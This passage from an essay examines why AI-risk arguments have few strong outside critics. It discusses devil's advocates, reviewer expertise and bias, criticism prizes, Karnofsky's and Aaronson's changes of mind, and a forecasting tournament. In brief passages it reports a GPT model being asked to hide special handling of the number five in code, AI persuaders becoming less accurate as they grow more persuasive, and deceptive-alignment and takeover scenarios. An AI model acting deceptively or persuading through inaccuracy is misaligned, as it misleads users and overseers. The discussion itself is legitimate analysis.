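A defence of devil's advocates in Time describes a similar custom in academic finance. Conference organisers assign each paper a discussant, who reads it beforehand and gives the audience an independent view. The discussant has to examine the paper but does not have to oppose it, so listeners can take any objection as sincere. The reviewers whom Open Philanthropy recruited for Carlsmith's report were in much the same position.

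The philosopher Agnes Callard gives a different reason for keeping devil's advocates. She thinks a group sometimes needs to reach a judgment it can fully call its own, for example when it decides to punish someone. An advocate who is "in the group but not of it" can protect the group's deliberation. This is a good argument for having internal critics, but it does not show that they find the same errors as real opponents.

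Researchers have begun to use language models as devil's advocates. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) tests one in groups where some members have more power than others. It looks at whether people feel safe, express their opinions and are satisfied with the discussion. These outcomes matter for people who keep quiet out of fear, but they do not show whether the groups make better decisions.

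*Amplifying Minority Voices* (2025) describes a system that presents the real opinions of people in the minority as its own, so the objection is sincere even though the system voicing it doesn't hold that view. Such a system might have suited the people who thanked Cremer and Kemp in private for their critical paper. Nemeth's results suggest a drawback, since her participants thought hardest when they faced someone who visibly held the view and might be talked out of it.

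### Whether closeness to a subject helps a judge

Insiders know more about AI safety than outsiders do, but they also have more at stake. Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured a similar trade-off at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where committees of scientists decide which medical research to fund. Her 2013 draft covered almost 100,000 applications. She counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. To judge rejected applications, she looked for papers in which the applicants published the same research anyway, and counted how often other scientists cited those papers.

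Bias leads reviewers to favour everyone in their own area, while expertise makes them better at telling strong work from weak. Suppose that distant reviewers fund 30 percent of strong proposals and 20 percent of weak ones. Close reviewers' expertise might change these figures to 40 and 10 percent, and a bias of 10 points would then raise them to 50 and 20 percent. The close reviewers would be biased, but they would still choose better than the distant ones.

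Li found both bias and expertise among reviewers close to an applicant. In the draft, each additional influential committee member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 percent, about as much as a modest improvement in the proposal would have. Committees with such members were also much better at recognising good work in the area. Expertise slightly outweighed bias. Excluding close reviewers would lower the average quality of funded projects by about 3 percent, according to the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017).

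*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes another experiment, in which 142 researchers each scored 15 medical proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150, without seeing the applicants' names. Reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, by up to 1.1 points on a ten-point scale. Boudreau and colleagues think this is because experts notice more of a proposal's faults. By contrast, Li found favouritism among NIH reviewers, which may be because they knew whose work they were judging and discussed it in committee.

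Boudreau and colleagues' finding supports the view that insiders are best placed to find detailed mistakes. But their reviewers also gave low scores to the most novel proposals, and a critic who rejects a field's usual way of dividing up a problem will often sound novel. Neither study asked anyone to judge whether a whole field rests on a mistake. A neuroscientist reviewing grants may prefer one project to another, but seldom has to consider whether neuroscience is worth funding.

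Some problems seem to suit people from outside the field. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 scientific problems that companies had failed to solve in their own laboratories and then posted on the website InnoCentive with cash prizes. More than 12,000 scientists looked at the details, and their submissions solved 49 of the problems. For example, a crystallographer used methods common in her field to explain a result that had baffled a company's toxicologists.

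Jeppesen and Lakhani asked solvers to rate how far each problem was from their expertise on a seven-point scale. Each step further away raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent. The evidence is fairly weak, because only 39 winners answered the survey and the result barely passed a loose significance test. The solvers had also chosen problems they thought they could handle. The companies had already tried the obvious approaches, so insiders had in effect already had a chance to solve the problems.

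Winners reported spending an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for unsuccessful entrants. Although the winners had an outside perspective, they still had to do this work. titotal argues that good AI sceptics are scarce because few people have a reason to put in this much time.

InnoCentive's problems also came with a test that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the solver. Jeppesen and Lakhani give the older example of the prize the British Parliament offered in 1714 for finding longitude at sea to within a stated accuracy. Isaac Newton, the chief scientific adviser, insisted that the answer had to come from astronomy, but John Harrison, a carpenter and clockmaker, solved the problem with a clock. A working clock could prove Newton wrong by a standard he accepted. Someone who thinks the AI risk argument fails has no comparable way to prove it to the judges.

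A panel with mixed expertise may be the best way to judge work whose merit is hard to test. *Beyond feasibility filters* (2026) reports an experiment in which 354 people evaluated 101 designs for a NASA robotic arm. Specialists were good at enforcing technical standards but overlooked improvements that drew on other fields. Experts from neighbouring fields were more open to new ideas but less rigorous. People with expertise in several fields were best at recognising designs that were both new and workable.

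### Insiders' lists and prizes for criticism

Grace's list of counterarguments is partly sincere dissent. She believes the gaps she describes are real, so a reader can argue with her about them and might persuade her. But she does not believe the AI risk argument fails as a whole. When she describes how the world might look if an objection were right, she is doing something closer to what Mill advised for people without opponents.

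Criticism written for prizes is harder to classify as sincere or assigned. The organisers ask for objections and pay for them, which resembles appointing a devil's advocate. But entrants choose their own arguments and may have believed them for years, much as the scientists on InnoCentive chose problems they already knew how to approach.

Writing an entry also takes far more effort than arguing the other side in a meeting. Nemeth discussed a similar exercise in her interview with Ilaria Schlitz, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. After the investment firm Finchwood Capital decides to buy a stock, it requires someone to spend several days writing a memo on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about it. Nemeth called this about as close to authentic dissent as a procedure can get. She gave no figures for how well it works.

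The largest contest in 2022 invited criticism of effective altruism in general and drew more than 300 entries. One of the top prizes went to Alex Bates, who used methods from health economics to find weaknesses in the cost-effectiveness model of GiveWell, which recommends charities. Another went to Jennifer Lin for a review of "biological anchors", a forecast of when AI will transform the world. The forecast is based on an estimate of the computing power such AI would need, made partly by comparison with the human brain. Lin doubted that the forecast should much affect anyone's views. Her review questioned influential evidence about timing, but it was not a rebuttal of the AI risk argument.

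Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest was about AI alone, and some of its winners disputed central premises. Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow shared first place for an essay on financial markets. People who expect to be much richer or dead soon have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. In a simple version of the model, the interest rate after inflation equals people's impatience plus expected growth plus the yearly chance of extinction. With impatience at 1 percent and growth at 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent, but it would be 31 percent if investors expected AI to raise growth to 30 percent. Rates were far lower than that, so the three concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI within decades. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, so the low rates were probably weaker evidence than they seemed.

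Quintin Pope, who later co-wrote the essay on counting arguments, won the other first prize. He argued that human evolution gives no reason to expect an AI's abilities to suddenly outpace its good behaviour. The second prizes went to David Wheaton, who put the chance of deceptive alignment arising by default below 1 percent, and to Zach Freitas-Groff, who estimated the risk of a takeover from the frequency of comparable events. Michael Cohen won a third prize for arguing that systems trained to imitate people are probably safe, although he had warned elsewhere about the dangers of other advanced systems. Bates won the other third prize for replacing the single probabilities in a Carlsmith-style argument with ranges. He found that a few very dangerous possibilities raised the average, while most carried a much lower risk.

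These entries were better than token opposition, since Pope and Wheaton evidently believed what they wrote, and the economists and Bates brought methods that AI safety researchers rarely used. But most of the winners already took part in the field's discussions, and all of them wrote in terms the judges were used to, such as probabilities and forecasts. No winner argued that the question itself was badly posed. We can't tell from the prizes alone whether critics who held that view stayed away or entered and lost, though someone could check by reading the losing entries.

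The judges' views changed little, but Nemeth would not regard that as proof of failure. She told Schlitz that the majority on a jury's first ballot predicts the verdict almost 90 percent of the time, so dissenters rarely win. A future contest could ask its judges to list the considerations on both sides before and after they read the entries, to test whether the entries at least improved their thinking.

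### From the laboratory to a working field

Participants in these experiments were mostly strangers who met for an hour or two. They had no careers or friendships at risk, and nobody could drive a dissenter out of the field. They were also hearing the objections for the first time. Someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years may have heard the same objection many times, and it may not prompt new thinking even when a sincere critic raises it.

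*The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller, 2018) combines data from 78 articles about top managers in real organisations who disagreed over strategy. Disagreement damaged their relationships and disrupted the exchange of information, the opposite of what happened among the students choosing a pilot.

Yuan, Yin and Sun (2025), in *The paradox of team conflict revisited*, analysed 268 samples of teams. Disagreement about the work itself had a very weak correlation with worse performance (−0.09), which varied widely between settings. Personal conflict had a stronger negative correlation (−0.28). Disagreement about the work looked more harmful when it went along with personal conflict, and less harmful where such disagreement was common.

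These are mostly correlations, so some teams may have argued because they were failing. The link was also stronger when team members rated their own performance, perhaps because people who have been quarrelling think badly of their team. Even so, the studies include personal conflict, which the laboratory leaves out. Nemeth's scripted dissenter was courteous and never had to work with the group again. A field whose critics lose friends, as Cremer and Kemp said they did, may get the personal conflict without much of the extra thinking.

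Researchers could repeat Nemeth's experiment in AI safety. They could give several hundred people in the field the same unfamiliar objection and randomly tell each person that it came from a sceptic who believed it, a colleague playing devil's advocate or a language model. To avoid lying to participants, they would need some sceptics who had written the objection sincerely and some colleagues who had written it as devil's advocates. The researchers could then compare how many new considerations each group listed on either side, and whether anyone still remembered the objection a year later.

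## Whether engaging with the arguments turns critics into insiders

When Krueger complained in 2019 that AI safety had no good critics, a commenter replied that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then Open Philanthropy, "used to be a critic, but then changed his mind." If other careful critics have done the same, outside critics are scarce partly because people stop calling them outsiders once they change their minds.

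Suppose twenty capable outsiders study the AI risk argument and fifteen come to accept it. Someone who counts outside critics a few years later will find only five of the twenty. The fifteen conversions are good evidence for the argument if its merits caused them, but poor evidence if new friends and salaries did.

### Karnofsky's critique

GiveWell's readers kept asking whether they should donate to the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend it.

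The institute hoped to design a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals reasonably matched what people want. Karnofsky imagined that it had a finished design, which a hundred of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent if anyone switched the AI on, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first.

He also thought the institute had overlooked the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, given the available data. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool displays it, along with its likely results and the alternatives, and leaves the decision to a person. Google Maps is a tool. It scores routes, shows the best one and has no reason to trick the driver. Almost all software worked this way, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to as well.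 He thought such a tool might help researchers solve the safety problem.

His third objection was that the institute's scenario depended on a sudden jump to one particular kind of AI. He thought it more than 90 percent likely that the contrast between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the organisation. He saw few endorsements from accomplished people, few measurable achievements, and no apparent basis for the belief that its staff were more rational than other people. In 2009 the organisation lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget.

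Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, read a draft of Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or deserved a clearer answer than the institute had published. In the comments, one admiring reader wrote that Karnofsky was the type of person the institute "desperately needs to hire." Others attacked the idea of tool AI. A system administrator described writing programs that answered a question and then, once they proved reliable, letting them act with as little human input as possible. AI developers have since turned chatbots into agents in much the same way.

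Karnofsky's critique was severe, but it was not an outside rebuttal. His first objection implies that even a carefully designed superintelligence would probably be a catastrophe, a gloomier outcome than the institute hoped for. He also called reducing extinction risks a relatively promising cause for donors. He needed to change his mind more about the institute than about the risk. Two years before the critique, in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), he had written that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion.

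### Why he changed his mind

Karnofsky described the change in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016. The most important part was his explanation of why so few experts had endorsed the institute's arguments. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that the experts on this one had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. He guessed these were about tools and agents.

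Karnofsky then went looking for the counterarguments. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's worries, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of seeming unserious, but did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing them. When Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it because its message was so close to the institute's. Instead it attracted a lot of favourable attention, and the prominent AI researcher Stuart Russell agreed there was a problem. Many of the book's points were apparently new to people in the field, and Karnofsky saw no AI researcher use his own argument about tools against it. After a conference in early 2015, he concluded that he had been wrong to believe there were hidden counterarguments.

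Someone can become much more worried about AI risk without hearing a new argument for it, by learning that experts cannot refute the existing one. Suppose a reader thinks the argument has a 20 percent chance of being right if no expert can refute it, but also thinks it 90 percent likely that some expert can. The reader's estimate is then 2 percent. If the reader learns that no expert has a refutation, the estimate rises to 20 percent.

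Researchers who have barely thought about a subject are unlikely to have a refutation ready, whether or not one exists. Karnofsky recognised that the experts had given the subject little thought, and decided that no established field had the relevant expertise. He therefore had good reason to stop treating their silence as evidence against the argument, though it was not much evidence for the argument either. The shortage of outside rebuttals helped change his mind, which left one fewer outside critic to write them.

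Olle Häggström, a mathematician who now works mostly on AI safety, finds it puzzling that people who study AI's present harms dismiss the danger of extinction but rarely explain what is wrong with the case for it (*On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, 2024). He takes their weak arguments as a sign that they have no strong ones, reasoning that they would use strong arguments if they had them. titotal's motivation gap would explain just as well why these critics rarely explain their objections.

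Karnofsky gave other reasons for his change of mind. Deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, made agents look easier to build than he had expected. They also made it harder to see how a system reached its answers, and he had been counting on that transparency. He also thought the institute had become better run, and he had come to respect effective altruists more, which gave him more confidence in arguments associated with them.

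He thought his changing social circle was a factor, "though a relatively minor one." He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute, but he saw little of other effective altruists outside work. He may be right, but people are not always aware of such influences, as De Cruz warned about philosophers of religion.

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he thinks humanity is handling the arrival of human-level AI about as badly as possible, but puts the odds of things going well at roughly 50/50. In 2016 he wrote that readers who shared his old outlook and found his reasons unpersuasive were not necessarily unreasonable.

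### Aaronson's move to OpenAI

Scott Aaronson had known about the AI risk community since around 2005 but kept his distance from it. In *OpenAI!* (2022), he announced that he was taking a year's leave from his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI. He had often doubted that superintelligent AI would destroy the world anytime soon, and had also asked what anyone could usefully do about the danger even if it was real.

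By 2022 Aaronson thought researchers could make progress. Paul Christiano, his former student, had helped lay the foundations of a mathematical theory, and people could test their intuitions on systems such as GPT-3. When readers of his blog had asked what would get him to work on the problem, Aaronson had said he would need a technical question he might be able to solve. Jan Leike of OpenAI saw the answer and asked him whether he was serious.

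Aaronson expected some people to sneer at him for waiting until the subject was respectable, and he admitted that he had waited. He could think of almost no research programme that had succeeded over decades against the opposition of mainstream scientists, so he thought waiting was sensible. He acknowledged that this reasoning might be self-serving.

The following spring, Aaronson told Filan (2023) that he had never wholeheartedly endorsed or dismissed the community's view of AI risk. He still found a sudden takeover implausible because he expected AI systems to learn deception gradually and to be bad at it first. When someone asked GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it put the trick in a condition called "not five", which Aaronson compared to a preschooler's attempt at deceit. He thought people might as well give up if an AI could leap from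 harmlessness to a perfect secret plot.

His leave lasted longer than planned, and he was still at OpenAI when he spoke to The Texas Orator (2024). He had joined the field without accepting its most alarming scenario. He had mainly changed his mind about whether the problem was ready for research, so counting him as a convert would overstate the AI risk argument's success.

### Three explanations

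The commenter who mentioned Karnofsky in 2019 also suggested that critics convert because there are many separate arguments for the risk, so anyone who studies them in detail is likely to find at least one convincing. This reverses Trammell's arithmetic, in which only about 33 percent of a random sample would accept all five steps. If there are instead five independent arguments for the same conclusion, and each convinces 20 percent of people, then about 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5) would find at least one convincing.

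The result would be the same if all five routes were bad arguments that each fooled a fifth of their audience, so a high conversion rate would not show that any of them was sound. The routes also share assumptions. For example, a sudden takeover and a gradual one both require AI that can outdo people. If 40 percent of people reject an assumption behind every route, the share convinced falls from 67 percent to about 40 percent.

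Careful critics could also convert often because people who are already half persuaded are the ones who study the argument. Or the critics may change their minds after taking jobs in the field and making friends there. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If researchers paid randomly chosen sceptics to study the argument | What the histories of converts should show |
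|---|---|---|
| There are many routes to the conclusion | Many would become worried, and more of them with longer study | Different people find different arguments convincing |
| The half-persuaded engage | Few would change their minds | Converts were sympathetic before they studied the subject closely |
| Colleagues and jobs change minds | Few would change their minds unless they also joined the field | The change follows a new job, a move or new friends |

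Karnofsky fits the second explanation best, because he thought AI carried enormous risks before he wrote his critique. He fits the third only partly. His views changed after he moved to San Francisco, but he had known people in the AI risk community since 2007 without adopting their priorities. The first has less support, because he mainly describes losing his reasons for doubt and doesn't attribute his change of mind to a new line of reasoning. Aaronson was also open to the idea beforehand, and his new job did not persuade him that a sudden takeover was likely.

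Two converts don't show how often critics change their minds, because both are well known partly for having changed theirs. Robin Hanson never converted, and one writer moved in the other direction, giving up the belief after reading David Deutsch.

### Eight weeks of argument between forecasters

The most useful test is a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. AI experts considered extinction much more likely than superforecasters did, and neither group persuaded the other much. Some readers, including Scott Alexander, suspected that many participants had not had enough time to absorb the arguments.

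The institute therefore organised an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which concerned and sceptical participants worked together for eight weeks to find out why they disagreed. They read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers might change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports the results.

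| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters and 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Risk of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same risk, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Chance of severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
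| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The percentages and dates are medians. Sceptics spent the equivalent of two working weeks on the subject and hardly changed their estimates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that almost anyone who studies the arguments will find a convincing one. Misunderstanding is a poor explanation, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics generally distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, but they said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their estimates.

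The concerned group changed its estimates more than the sceptics did, and in the sceptics' direction. But three of the six who lowered their estimates said they did so because AI risk had begun to get attention from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4.

Eleven sceptics are too few to rule out occasional conversions. If one in ten people like them would convert, a group of eleven would still have a 31 percent chance of containing no converts. The institute had also recruited people who disagreed strongly. Anyone the arguments could easily persuade had probably stopped being a sceptic by then, so an undecided newcomer might have changed their views more than these participants did.

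The disagreement also looks smaller when the question is broader than existential catastrophe. An event counted as one only if it caused human extinction or a collapse of the economy or population lasting at least a million years, so a permanent loss of control that left billions of people alive would not qualify. Some of the sceptics disliked their label. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another claimed to be concerned about the risk despite being in the sceptical camp. So some people who look like outside critics already accept, without having been converted, that AI risk deserves serious work.

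One finding gives some support to the idea that peers influence people's views. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would take a trusted peer's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence, but they could not rule out a wish to fit in.

Opponents in other fields seldom convert each other either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents, about 34 percent said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24 percent reported no shift, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. Scholars rarely gave up their original theories, though many developed a more nuanced view of the problem.

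Narayanan and Kapoor have debated the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, and some of them wrote an article together in 2025. Each side now knows the other's position well, but neither has persuaded the other.

Engagement can also change someone's reasons while leaving them worried. In a long online exchange, one participant argued that chatbots that follow instructions should make people more optimistic about controlling AI. A much more worried participant partly agreed, and had become more hopeful about the technical problem several times over the years. But this person had also become less hopeful that companies and governments would coordinate, and still put the chance of doom above 50 percent.

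### Experiments with essays and conversations

In 2016, Scott Alexander ran a simpler test, the *AI Persuasion Experiment*, on his blog Slate Star Codex. He asked readers to read an essay explaining AI risk and answer questions about it. Readers whose surnames began with A to M took one version of the experiment, and the rest took another. Because the split was unrelated to readers' opinions of AI, a comparison between the versions is fairly trustworthy. But the readers were volunteers who could stop whenever they lost interest, and he assigned none of them a sceptic's essay.

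One reader reported that the essay did little to reconcile its assumptions with their own, because they could not see how a machine whose only goal was making paperclips could count as intelligent. More arguments about what such a machine would do are unlikely to help someone who doubts that it could exist.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which AI models tried to persuade British adults about political issues. The UK's AI Security Institute reported that persuasion worked best in long conversations full of information, which people might not choose to have outside an experiment. The techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, so people may change their minds without having heard a good argument.

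Beliefs that seem fixed can change when someone addresses a person's own reasons for holding them. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* cites earlier work in which a personalised, evidence-based conversation with an AI durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. The keen believers Sempere describes also claimed to win over sceptics one at a time.

### How to separate the explanations

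A better study would invite a random sample of, say, university economists and machine-learning researchers. It would have to pay enough for most of them to take part, including those who find the subject silly. The researchers would first record everyone's estimate of AI risk, then randomly assign each person to study one line of argument, five lines of argument or something unrelated. Everyone who read about AI risk would also read the best replies from sceptics.

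If the many-routes explanation is right, people who study five lines of argument should end up more worried than those who study one. With the invented figures used earlier, 67 percent of the first group would be convinced, compared with 20 percent of the second. If the half-persuaded explanation is right, most people in both groups would barely change their views, and the few converts would mostly have been sympathetic at the start. The researchers would need to follow up with everyone who dropped out, because otherwise the results would leave out people who found the argument absurd, as the field does in Trammell's model.

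Having people only read the arguments can't test the influence of jobs and colleagues. AI safety fellowships with more good applicants than places could choose among them by lottery, and researchers could compare the winners with the losers two years later. The applicants would already be interested in the risk, so the comparison would show how much joining the field changes people who are half persuaded. To learn whether joining can convert sceptics, researchers could pay some sceptics to spend several months with a safety team and others to study the same material alone.

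Participants could also write down the strongest objection they know, once before the study and once after. Independent judges could then rate the objections without knowing who wrote each one or when, to assess whether people who become insiders turn into better or worse critics.
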